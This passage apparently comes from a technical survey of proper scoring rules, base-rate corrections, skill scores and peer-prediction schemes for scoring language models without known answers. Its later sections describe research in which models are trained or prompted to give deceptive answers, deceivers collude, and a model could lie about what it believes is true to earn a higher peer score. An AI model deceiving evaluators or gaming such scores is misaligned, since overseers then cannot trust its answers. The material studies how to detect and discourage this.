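The correction can make a large difference. Suppose the scan is positive for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, so the model outputs 0.8 or 0.2. Of 1,000 patients in the clinic, 80 sick and 180 healthy ones have a positive scan, so the corrected probability of sickness after a positive scan is 80/260, or about 0.31. The uncorrected model's average Brier score in the clinic is 0.84, which is worse than the 0.91 from ignoring the scans and giving every patient a probability of 0.1. The corrected model scores 0.925.

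Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, derive this correction and state that it is valid only if sick patients in the clinic produce the same mix of scans as sick patients in the training data, and likewise for healthy patients. This condition holds automatically if the hospital balanced its data by discarding healthy patients at random. It is also plausible when the disease causes what the scan shows and only its frequency differs between places. It fails if, for example, the clinic sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease, when the signs are fainter.

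The correction is also wrong when the evidence causes the outcome, as when today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain. If rain becomes more common because low-pressure systems do, the chance of rain given a particular atmosphere may not have changed, and a forecast that was right before needs no adjustment. When a language model faces unfamiliar questions, the chance of an outcome given the evidence may change, and so may the evidence that accompanies a given outcome. For example, the reasoning behind correct answers about state capitals may look quite different from the reasoning behind correct answers about medicine.

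The model's probabilities must also be accurate for the training population, because any error in the log-odds remains after the correction for the clinic. If the model outputs 0.9 when the correct probability is 0.8, its error in training is 0.10. After the correction, it outputs 0.5 instead of 0.31, an error of 0.19.

### Scores as averages over decisions

A developer who must choose a model before she knows where hospitals will use it can test the model over a range of base rates, since she doesn't know which one to correct for. The method comes from a result Mark Schervish published in 1989, mentioned in the first section.

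Suppose a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease is above a threshold t. This is the best policy if treating a healthy patient costs t and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − t. If she relies on a forecast p, she treats a healthy patient by mistake when t is below p, and leaves a sick one untreated when t is above p. Averaging these costs over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) on each, gives the forecast a loss of

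∫ w(t) · t dt, from 0 to p, if the patient is healthy

∫ w(t) · (1 − t) dt, from p to 1, if the patient is sick.

These are the Brier losses, p² and (1 − p)², when w(t) = 2, and the logarithmic losses, −ln(1 − p) and −ln p, when w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). Schervish showed that every proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome is such an average with non-negative weights. Conversely, any such weights give a proper rule, because the doctor makes the best decision at every threshold if p is the true probability.

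The RLCR reward has the same structure. Tan and colleagues start from a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above t. They prove that averaging such quizzes over t always gives a reward that deliberate errors can't increase in expectation. Weighting each t by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward.

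Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use the weights to answer a 2017 objection by Assel and others that the Brier score gives equal importance to all thresholds, including many that no doctor would use. Their remedy is to average only over plausible thresholds. If doctors order a biopsy at some threshold between 5% and 20%, the tester can raise every forecast below 0.05 to 0.05, lower every forecast above 0.20 to 0.20, and then compute the Brier score as usual. For a healthy patient, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 now have the same loss, since either would lead to a biopsy. The restricted score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because it ignores differences that affect no decision.

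Such scores are still uncommon. The same researchers used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. They found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used logarithmic loss.

### Testing over a range of base rates

Uncertainty about the base rate is equivalent to uncertainty about the threshold. Flores, Smith and colleagues give the example of testing for syphilis, where a missed case is 10 to 100 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. If it is 30 times as bad, a doctor should treat when the odds of disease are above 1/30, a probability of about 3%. For a model trained on balanced data, this means treating when its uncorrected output is above 0.77 if 1% of patients are infected, and above 0.23 if 10% are. If the base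 rate may be anywhere between 1% and 10%, the decision depends on it only when the output is between 0.23 and 0.77. A score for this use should not distinguish an output of 0.9 from 0.99.

The tester must also decide how much weight to give each base rate in the range. Flores and colleagues spread the weight evenly over the log-odds, because the frequency of a disease can differ between populations by factors of ten. Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, about half the weight then lies on each side of 1 in 1,000. They prove that the average benefit of the resulting decisions equals a clipped version of the logarithmic score, apart from constants that are the same for every model. In the syphilis example, the tester would:

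- convert each output to what it would be if half the patients were infected;
- multiply its odds by 30, the ratio of the two costs;
- move results below 0.90 up to 0.90 and results above 0.99 down to 0.99, these limits being one minus the highest and lowest base rates;
- apply the logarithmic rule, giving infected patients 30 times the total weight of uninfected ones.

This works only if the cost ratio is known and the mix of test results within each group, infected and uninfected patients, is the same as in the test data. If the costs also vary, the researchers consider the resulting formulas too opaque for practical use.

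A score with this structure can also distinguish poor ranking from poor calibration, two faults that common measures confuse. Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in intensive care. The area under the ROC curve, which measures only how well a model ranks patients, was higher for African American patients than for white patients. In their data, the model did more sharply separate African American patients who died from those who survived, but its probabilities for them were badly miscalibrated, while those for white patients were almost perfectly calibrated. The clipped score measures both effects in the same units, so the tester can see which is larger. The public dataset included too few African American patients to support conclusions beyond that dataset.

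### Why a skill score can reward a false forecast

Testers often try to make scores from different places comparable by turning them into *skill scores*:

skill = 1 − (average loss of the model / average loss of a reference forecast).

Skill scores often use the test sample's base rate as their reference. That base rate depends on the outcomes the model is forecasting, so Gneiting and Raftery's warning that skill scores are generally improper applies.

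Suppose a forecaster knows nine of the ten outcomes in a sample, one positive and eight negative, and gives the last case an even chance of being positive. If it is positive, the sample's base rate is 0.2 and the reference forecast has an average Brier loss of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it is negative, the base rate is 0.1 and the reference loss is 0.09. The skill score divides her loss by the reference loss, so the same error lowers her score more when the last case is negative.

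This has the same effect as a stake in the outcome. In the odds formula from the first section, a point is worth 1/0.16 if the event happens and 1/0.09 if it doesn't. Her best report therefore has odds of 0.09/0.16, or a probability of 0.36, although she believes 0.5. Her best report rises to 0.48 in a sample of 100 with ten positives among the other cases, and to 0.498 in a sample of 1,000 with 100 positives among the others. The distortion shrinks because one outcome hardly changes the base rate of a large sample. Averaging skill scores from many small samples does not remove it, because each score's denominator is still distorted.

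If the tester compares two models on a single sample, their skill scores have the same denominator, so the model with the lower Brier loss also has the higher skill. When she averages over samples, she can fix the reference loss in advance, for example from older data. She can also subtract the reference loss instead of dividing by it. The subtracted amount does not depend on the model's forecasts, so a truthful forecast remains best even if the reference uses the test sample's own base rate.

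## Can a large and varied pool of reporters make up for differing priors?

Developers also want to train and test language models on work that nobody can check, such as a long legal argument or a proof beyond the examiner's ability. They can still compare models' answers with one another, but the scores then depend on somebody's prior again. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proposes a peer-prediction method for language models and calls the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to using it. It offers a theorem that removes this assumption if the participating models are numerous and varied enough.

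### An expert that predicts one answer from another

The method has *participants*, whose answers the designer wants to score, and *experts*, which only make predictions. An expert first predicts one participant's answer to a question without help, then predicts it again after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant earns the gain in log probability:

pay = ln(probability of the peer's answer, given hers) − ln(probability of the peer's answer without it).

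The designer repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. She scores each expert's two predictions with the logarithmic rule, so an expert does best by stating its true probabilities.

When the expert is a language model, the designer can read its probabilities directly instead of asking for them. The designer shows the model three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question, and records the probability that it would write the peer's exact answer. In an example about the law of evidence, seeing one participant's answer lowers the model's log probability for another's from −309.0 to −325.4, so the first participant scores −16.4 on that comparison.

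The hotel guests from the earlier sections are a smaller example. Suppose the expert shares the prior under which 62.5% of hotels are well run. Under that prior, the chance that a guest will say "good" is 0.75. It rises to 0.8 if another guest at the same hotel said "good" and falls to 0.6 if she said "bad".

| Her report | Pay if the peer says "good" | Pay if the peer says "bad" | Expected pay after a good stay | Expected pay after a bad stay |
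|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.065 | −0.223 | 0.007 | −0.051 |
| "Bad" | −0.223 | 0.470 | −0.085 | 0.054 |

A guest does best by telling the truth after either kind of stay. The designer does not need to know the prior, because the expert supplies the forecasts.

The method adapts a three-person mechanism from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023). One person predicts a second person's answer, and a third supplies information. The second and third don't know in advance which of those two roles they will have. The mechanism allows "asymmetric priors", meaning that the three people's opinions can relate to one another in different ways, as when friends judge a political debate by different criteria. All three must still hold the same joint distribution over everyone's opinions.

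### Why honesty pays under a shared prior

The proof uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from one distribution p to another distribution f:

D(p‖f) = sum over outcomes t of p(t) · ln(p(t)/f(t)).

This divergence is the loss, described in the first section, that someone who believes p expects from reporting f under the logarithmic rule. Because that rule is strictly proper, the divergence is zero if p and f are the same and positive otherwise.

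Let p(t|s) be the shared probability that a peer answers t when a participant's honest answer is s. If she reports another answer r, the expert forecasts p(t|r) instead. The unaided prediction is the same either way and cancels, so honesty beats the lie by

sum over t of p(t|s) · ln(p(t|s)/p(t|r)) = D(p(·|s)‖p(·|r)) ≥ 0.

For the satisfied guest this is 0.092, the difference between 0.007 and −0.085 in the table. For the disappointed guest it is 0.105.

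Qiu and colleagues also prove that no other equilibrium pays a participant more than the honest one. Averaged over her possible answers, an honest participant's pay per peer is the *mutual information* between her answer and the peer's, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. In the hotel example it is 0.019. Garbling or withholding answers cannot increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. If every guest says "good", the expert's two predictions are identical and all the guests earn zero. If every guest swaps "good" and "bad", they earn the same 0.019 as honest guests, because the expert will learn to read the swapped labels.

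The theorem is that honesty maximises every agent's pay, but the proof covers only participants. An expert facing honest guests expects a total logarithmic score of about −1.1 for its two predictions. If all the guests say "good", the expert can predict every answer with certainty and score zero, the highest score. Schoenebeck and Yu keep the total payments from rewarding predictable answers by subtracting the score of the unaided prediction from the informant's pay three times instead of once. The three people's total pay is then twice the mutual information, so as a group they gain nothing by agreeing on a fixed answer. Qiu and colleagues drop the factor of three to make the scores more stable, so an expert that could influence the participants would have a reason to encourage predictable answers.

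The pseudocode for the basic version differs from the proof in a second way, because it also pays a participant for helping the expert predict her own answer. The legal illustration includes these amounts in its totals. Once the expert has seen her answer, it can predict that answer perfectly, so this payment is larger for rarer answers. In the hotel example, a satisfied guest gets an extra 1.10 for saying "bad", while lying reduces her payment by only 0.092 per peer. She would need at least 13 peers for honesty to pay more. Neither the proof nor the pseudocode for the version used in the theorem on differing priors includes this payment.

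### When the expert's prior is different

Let u be a participant's own belief about her peer, and f(·|s) the expert's forecast after seeing the answer s. Her expected gain from reporting r instead of her honest answer s is

D(u‖f(·|s)) − D(u‖f(·|r)).

She therefore tells the truth if her belief is closer, by this measure, to the forecast that follows her honest answer than to any other forecast. The second term is never negative, so she can gain at most D(u‖f(·|s)) by lying.

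The optimist thinks 86% of hotels are well run, so even after a bad stay she believes her peer has a 0.72 chance of saying "good". Her divergence from the expert's forecast is 0.032 if she says "bad" and 0.018 if she says "good", so she lies, expecting to gain 0.014. With one expert, the threshold is 0.707, the same as when the site used the logarithmic rule with its own prior. The expert's prior has replaced the site's and can be wrong in the same way.

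Several experts can do better. Suppose one expert shares the optimist's prior and another shares the pessimist's, under which 43% of hotels are well run. The designer averages their probabilities before taking logarithms.

| Experts | Forecast after "good" | Forecast after "bad" | Threshold for saying "good" | Optimist after a bad stay | Pessimist after a good stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, prior 62.5% | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.707 | Lies | Truthful |
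| One optimist | 0.867 | 0.721 | 0.800 | Truthful | Lies |
| One pessimist | 0.730 | 0.552 | 0.645 | Lies | Truthful |
| One of each, averaged | 0.799 | 0.636 | 0.722 | Truthful | Truthful |

Neither expert alone keeps both guests honest, but their average does. The designer has found a workable threshold without knowing anyone's prior.

A larger pool makes a balanced mix more likely. If half the population are optimists, ten experts chosen at random will include three or fewer optimists about one time in six. With exactly three, the threshold falls to 0.691 and the optimist can gain 0.023 by lying. With thousands of experts, the threshold would almost always be close to 0.722.

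But once the pool is large, its forecasts hardly change, so the payments are effectively a fixed table. The limit from the section on tolerance then applies, so a single threshold can cover only guests whose prior odds differ by at most a factor of nine. Here it covers guests who think that between 41% and 86% of hotels are well run. After a bad stay, a guest who puts the share at 99% still thinks there is a 0.88 chance that her peer had a good one. She expects to gain 0.13 by saying "good", and adding more experts from the same population will not change that.

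### The theorem for differing priors

Qiu and colleagues assume that each of the n participants and m experts has their own prior over everyone's honest answers, and that these priors are independent draws from one population. Two constants limit how extreme the population can be.

I₀ is the largest change that learning one participant's answer can make to the log probability of another's under any one prior. In a population of optimists and pessimists, the largest change comes when a bad stay raises an optimist's probability of another bad stay from 0.156 to 0.279. This is a factor of 1.79, so I₀ is ln 1.79, or about 0.58.

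L₀ is the largest log ratio between the probabilities that two priors give the same answer, so it limits how far they can disagree about any single answer. The pessimist puts the chance of a bad stay at 0.328 and the optimist puts it at 0.156. The ratio is 2.1, so L₀ is ln 2.1, or about 0.74.

The theorem says that if n and m are both large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, honest reporting by everyone is an ε-equilibrium. The number required is proportional to

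(I₀ + L₀)/ε,

multiplied by a logarithm that grows with the number of possible answers, with 1/ε and with 1/δ. If everyone shares a prior, the experts are interchangeable and one is enough.

The constants are finite if, for example, everyone gives every option on a multiple-choice question at least a 1% chance, whatever the other participants answer, but infinite if someone thinks an answer is impossible that others consider possible. Qiu and colleagues also remark that each participant can hold her own view of how priors are distributed in the population, because her incentives depend on what she expects of others, not on whether those expectations are correct.

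### How the proof works

The proof first assumes that there are infinitely many participants and that each one's prior equals an average of the population's priors. It then proceeds in three steps.

1. The experts are a random sample of the population, so their combined forecasts should be close to those of the average prior. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the mean of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, makes this precise. With enough experts, an honest participant's pay is within ε/2 of what it would be if every expert held the average prior.
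2. If every expert held the average prior, the shared-prior theorem would apply. Honesty would beat any lie by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so no lie could pay more.
3. Replacing the average prior with the actual experts can change a liar's pay by another ε/2. A lie can therefore gain at most ε.

Finally, the proof drops the assumption that every participant holds the average prior. It applies Hoeffding's inequality again, this time to the sum over a participant's peers. The terms in this sum are bounded because the bounds I₀ and L₀ ensure that any two priors' probabilities for a pair of answers differ by a factor of at most e^(2I₀ + 2L₀).

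Qiu and colleagues compare the argument to proofs that a model trained on a large sample will also do well on the population the sample came from. The comparison fits the experts, whose individual quirks cancel out in a large pool. It fits the participants less well, because each of them decides what to report using only her own prior.

### How large the pool has to be

Suppose a question has four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ is 2, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The theorem then requires about 1,474 participants and as many experts. Scoring one question would involve about 3.2 billion combinations of a participant, a peer and an expert. If the only limit on the priors is that every option has at least a 1% chance, I₀ + L₀ can be as high as 9.2, and the requirement rises to more than 6,700 participants and as many experts.

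Free text requires far more participants and experts, because the logarithm of the number of possible answers grows in proportion to their length. For answers of about a thousand characters, the same settings require more than a million participants and a million experts. Even that is too few, because those settings assume an I₀ of 2, and I₀ cannot be that low for such answers. In the legal illustration, seeing one answer changed the log probability of another by 16.4. If those are an expert's real probabilities, I₀ is at least 16.4 and the requirement is more than eight times as large.

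An ε of 0.1 is also large compared with what guests earn in the hotel example. Honest guests earn only 0.019 per peer on average, and a guest who shares the expert's prior but always reports "good" loses only 0.026 compared with telling the truth. An ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1 therefore does not guarantee that guests will report bad stays at all. Reducing ε to 0.01 would make the guarantee meaningful in this example, but would multiply the required numbers by more than ten.

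These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. Two well-chosen experts were enough for the optimist and the pessimist. Qiu and colleagues use at most a few dozen models in their experiments, so the theorem would not explain any success in them.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the requirement depends on ε. In Qiu and colleagues' version of 28 January 2026, the theorem has a 1/ε dependence, but the proof attributes to the theorem a term of

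(16L₀/ε²) · ln(L₀/ε² + 1/δ).

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1 and the other settings are unchanged, this term alone is about 7,660, five times the theorem's figure. Hoeffding's inequality normally gives the 1/ε² form, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

A sharper argument, which the published proof does not use, might show that on the order of 1/ε experts are enough. A participant can gain at most the divergence between her belief and the forecast that follows her honest answer. For small errors, that divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of experts m grows. This holds only if her belief matches the forecast that the pool eventually settles on.

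### Two kinds of average

The theorem applies to a version of the method that takes the logarithm of the experts' average probability, as in the two-expert example. The average prior in the proof is instead a geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. After a "bad" report, the optimist's and pessimist's probabilities have ordinary averages of 0.636 for "good" and 0.364 for "bad". Their geometric means are 0.631 and 0.354, which add up to 0.985 rather than 1.

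As the pool grows, its averaged forecast approaches the ordinary mean, so Hoeffding's inequality cannot show that it is close to the geometric mean. The Kullback–Leibler step also needs probabilities that add up to one, which geometric means generally don't. Rescaling them would fix this, but the proof would still have to connect them to the forecasts that the algorithm uses. The basic version of the method leads to geometric means because it adds the experts' log scores, but the theorem does not cover that version.

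In the hotel example, the choice makes little difference. Averaging logarithms moves the threshold from 0.722 to 0.729, and both guests still tell the truth. The choice can matter more with long answers, where an expert may give a peer's wording a probability near zero. One such expert can dominate an average of logarithms but has little effect on an average of probabilities.

### A participant who knows that her prior is unusual

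The last step of the proof has a more serious problem. Adding peers does not bring a participant's beliefs closer to the population's, because she uses the same prior to predict all of them. Her prior averages out only if one also averages over the priors she might have had. The proof therefore supports at most an *ex ante* guarantee, which compares honesty with a fixed policy of lying before anyone knows which prior she will have. Qiu and colleagues also describe honesty as optimal ex ante in their remarks. The usual definition of an ε-equilibrium is stricter, since it considers what a reporter would gain by lying, given the beliefs she actually has.

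A trick question illustrates the difference. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common answers, and 90% of the population think that any two participants will agree with probability 0.9. The other 10% think the same about everyone except a participant called Clara. They think she sees through the trick that misleads everyone else, so she will agree with each of the others with probability 0.1. Here L₀ is 0 and I₀ is 1.61, so the population is less extreme than the one in the four-answer calculation.

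When Clara says "yes", a large pool of experts gives an average probability of 0.82 that a peer will also say "yes". If Clara is one of the 10%, she expects to earn −0.87 per peer by answering honestly and 0.34 by giving the opposite answer. However many participants and experts there are, she gains 1.21 by lying, which is twelve times the allowed ε. She has a 10% chance of holding this prior, twice the failure rate δ that the theorem allows.

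Before Clara knows her prior, a policy of always reversing her answer would lose her 0.97 on average, because it loses 1.21 in nine cases out of ten and gains 1.21 in the tenth. The ex ante guarantee therefore holds for her. But it leaves out the policy she would prefer, which is to tell the truth unless she turns out to be one of the 10%. Letting each participant have her own view of the population does not help either, because Clara already knows what most people think and that she disagrees.

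This agrees with Radanovic and Faltings's result that no payment for signals alone is strictly truthful for every prior. The method adds forecasts from experts, but these contain nothing about what Clara believes. Witkowski and Parkes could accommodate any prior because they asked each reporter for her own forecast before and after her observation.

In their conference slides for the paper, Qiu and colleagues still list removing the assumption of a shared prior as a question for future research. They recommend a large, varied group for two other problems: a participant earns nothing for revealing information unconnected to anyone else's answer, and participants might collude. In a big enough group, she can never be sure that nobody shares her information, and collusion is harder to organise. They describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

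How much Clara's problem matters for language models depends on how they learn to maximise the score. Qiu and colleagues consider two ways. In the first, training rewards a model for high-scoring answers. Training then depends on the score each answer actually earns, averaged over the training questions, so the model's own beliefs about its peers don't matter, just as they didn't in training against known answers. In the formula for the gain from lying, the actual frequency of the peers' answers replaces the belief u. The model gains nothing by lying if the experts' forecasts are close enough to those frequencies, and a large pool helps if the experts make different mistakes.

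The theorem guarantees this variety by assuming that the priors are drawn independently, but language models learn from much of the same text and may share misconceptions. If every expert expects its peers to fall for a trick that the peers actually see through, adding more such experts will not correct the forecast. Scoring the experts' predictions and training them on those scores could correct it.

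In the second way, a model works out what would score well while it is answering, so its beliefs about its peers and the experts determine its answer. If it expects the other models to miss something it has noticed, it has the same reason as Clara to give the answer it thinks is wrong.

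## Experiments with language models scored against each other

Qiu and colleagues proved their theorem for pools of thousands, but their experiments used two to sixteen participants and at most six experts, all of them language models released in 2024 or earlier. The questions came from existing test sets with known answers, which the researchers hid from the scoring method and used only to check its results. They compared peer prediction with the usual alternative, in which a *judge model* marks each answer from 1 to 10.

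### Repairing a deceptive model

The dataset had 37,079 questions on 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. The researchers damaged Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which they had instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to a question with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

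The undamaged model answered 50.8% of the questions correctly. The table gives its accuracy after three amounts of deceptive training, and after the repair.

| Deceptive training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say that the repair recovers "most" of the lost accuracy, though it recovers only 50% to 60%. The same training recovered less when a judge model chose the pairs, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or the much larger Mistral-7B.

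The researchers scored all the pairs before the repair began, so the model had no chance to look for answers that would fool the expert. The result therefore shows the scores usually ranked the honest copies above the deceptive one. Qiu and colleagues also take it as evidence that peer prediction withstands optimisation pressure, but testing that would require scoring the model's new answers as it learns.

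### Weak experts and strong participants

In another set of experiments, all the participants were copies of one model. Qiu and colleagues prompted some to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. They repeated this with three participant models of 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters and six experts of 135 million to 7 billion. They measured how well an answer's score predicted whether it was honest, using the average logarithmic loss of forecasts based on the score. Giving every answer a 50% chance of being honest results in a loss of 0.69.

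Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers better as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. A judge model's scores predicted honesty worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Giving the judges worked examples did not change how the two methods compared overall.

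Qiu and colleagues explain this with a courtroom analogy, in which the expert is a juror and the participant it is scoring is an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony hardly affects what the juror expects others to say. A weak juror relies on the testimony, so honest testimony improves the juror's predictions a lot and deceptive testimony makes them worse, which widens the gap between the scores for honesty and deception.

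Tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model produced a less regular pattern. The next table shows the share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher, for participants drawn from six models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters.

| Expert | Average over six participant models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 62% | 53% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74% | 66% | 81% |
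| Qwen2.5, 3B | 58% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 72% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 73% | 67% | 80% |
| SmolLM, 360M | 70% | 54% | 80% |

The honest copy won 73% of the time on average when the expert was smaller than the participants and 65% when it was larger, so the general trend still holds. But the best expert on average was one of the two largest, and results differed much more between the two 7B experts than between a 7B and a 0.5B Qwen model. A designer would therefore have to choose the expert by trial. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several on a small set of questions with known answers, so their method may still need some ground truth.

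### Why the theorem does not explain these results

The theorem compares what one participant earns from honesty with what the same participant would earn from lying. The experiments mostly compare the scores of two different participants, and with only two participants, an expert that follows the rules of probability must give both the same score for helping it predict the other. If s and t are the two answers, then

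ln [P(t | s) / P(t)] = ln [P(s, t) / (P(s) · P(t))] = ln [P(s | t) / P(s)].

The middle expression is the same whichever answer the expert sees first.

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues motivate peer prediction with a puzzle from a 1982 college entrance exam about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who thinks it is 3 has no reason to expect a 4. This suggests that the better-informed person's answer should be more useful for predicting the other's.

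Suppose an expert thinks Alice will say 4 with probability 0.4, Bob will say 3 with probability 0.6, and both will happen with probability 0.3. Seeing Alice's 4 raises the probability of Bob's 3 from 0.6 to 0.75, and seeing Bob's 3 raises the probability of Alice's 4 from 0.4 to 0.5. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.25, so Alice and Bob get the same score.

Real language models do not keep their probabilities consistent in this way. In the legal example from the last section, seeing one participant's answer made another's harder to predict, while seeing the second answer made the first easier to predict. The courtroom analogy also depends on this inconsistency, because in it false testimony misleads a juror. Some of the separation may also come from rewarding participants for helping the expert predict their own answers, if the experiments included that reward as the basic pseudocode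 does. Either way, the success of small experts in two-participant tests might not hold for models other than those tested.

### Predicting which answers are correct

An honest answer can be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues also measured the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness. The models that took part ranged from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, judge model |
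|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with the three smallest models, and the judge did better with the three largest. The 7B judge had the highest correlation of all. With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. A designer who has a model about as capable as the participants would do better to use it as a judge.

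Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, which they say gives low values even if the score separates the labels perfectly. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, this can explain only a small part of the shortfall. A bell-shaped score that perfectly separated correct from incorrect answers would have a correlation of about 0.80 if half the answers were correct. The comparison also cannot explain why the correlation with a 7B expert is negative.

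The negative value may arise because the calculation pools easy and hard questions. On an easy question, a strong expert might give a peer's correct answer a probability of 0.90 unaided and 0.95 when shown another correct answer, a gain of 0.05 in natural log probability. On a hard question, it might give a peer's wrong answer a probability of 0.3 unaided and 0.5 when shown the same mistake, a gain of 0.51. The wrong answer then scores about ten times as high as the correct one. This would be consistent with the theorem, which compares different answers to the same question, but it would make comparisons of scores across questions misleading.

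Averaging scores over whole subjects gives better results. With Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, the larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50 overall, but varied widely by subject.

| Subjects | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
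| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 0.66 |
| All others | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Qiu and colleagues describe these as correlations across 123 STEM domains and 132 others, although the dataset has only 85 domains. The total, 255, is three times 85, so each data point is probably one model's result in one domain. Part of the correlation could then come from larger models being both more accurate and higher-scoring. But the researchers also compared the models in pairs, and found that a model's lead in score tended to be larger in domains where its lead in accuracy was larger.

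### Collusion and shared mistakes

When most participants are honest, a score that only measured similarity to the majority would also favour honest answers. Qiu and colleagues tested for this with honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, so neither group was a majority. Smaller experts again separated the groups better. The pattern also held when the deceptive participant was MisleadLM, a model that became misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

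Changing the number of deceivers gave mixed results. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy deceived, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three did. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one or two copies deceived, but the evidence was conflicting when three did.

The researchers also rescored individual participants using SmolLM-360M, switching one participant's answer between honest and deceptive while keeping the others' answers fixed. This comparison shows a participant's incentive, because each participant can change only its own answer. Honest answers scored higher overall, even with three deceivers.

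The Mistral result is what a consistent expert would produce if the deceptive copies told similar lies. Seeing one lie would then help the expert predict another, just as one honest answer helps it predict another, so the larger group would score higher. SmolLM's better result depends on its treating the two kinds of answer differently, which another small model might not do. Qiu and colleagues suggest adding people to the pool of models to make collusion harder, but have not tested this.

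Models can also give the same wrong answer without colluding. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines how often two independent wrong answers from the same model to the same problem match. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a model gave 339 distinct answers when it reasoned first and 522 when it did not. With fewer distinct answers, two wrong ones are more likely to match. In 280 comparisons across eight models and five test sets, weighting each answer by the model's confidence never gave a statistically significant improvement over a simple majority vote.

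Different models may also make the same mistakes. Stanford AI Lab states, in a post about the 2026 paper *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, that language models are better at predicting what other models will say than what is true. If so, even a very good expert could reward the popular answer over the correct one.

### Other methods without ground truth

Several other groups have scored or trained language models by comparing their answers. The methods differ in whether they need a common prior.

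**Peer elicitation games.** In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), several models judge answers, and each earns a score for how its judgements relate to another's over a batch of questions. The score is based on a determinant, which the hotel example can illustrate. Two truthful guests at the same hotel both say "good" 60% of the time and both say "bad" 10% of the time, and each of the two ways of disagreeing has a 15% chance. The determinant is

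0.60 × 0.10 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

If one guest reports half of her bad stays as good, the determinant falls by half, to 0.01875. If she always says "good", it is zero. The optimist and the pessimist would put different numbers into the formula, but each would still expect a lie to shrink the result, so the method does not need a common prior. Reversing every answer changes only the determinant's sign, so its size cannot distinguish reversed answers from honest ones.

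The method instead assumes that all the questions in a batch follow the same joint distribution and that the judges' reports are independent once the truth is fixed. The paper argues that separate models satisfy the second condition because each processes its input on its own, but two models trained on similar text can share a misconception without communicating. On balanced yes-or-no questions, two models that are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes have a determinant of 0.16. If they make all the same mistakes, the determinant is 0.25, the highest possible value, however often they are wrong, so a high score is then poor evidence of accuracy.

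*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) applies peer prediction to the documents that a language model summarises. The system splits a draft summary into claims, determines each source's position on every claim, and scores the sources for informative agreement. It then removes unreliable sources and rewrites the summary. Jiang et al. prove that truthful reporting is best for a source, and report that the summaries became more accurate and harder to manipulate. Their score adapts the multi-task approach, in which agreement on many claims can replace a common prior. Sources that copy from one another would still be a problem, because their agreement adds no evidence.

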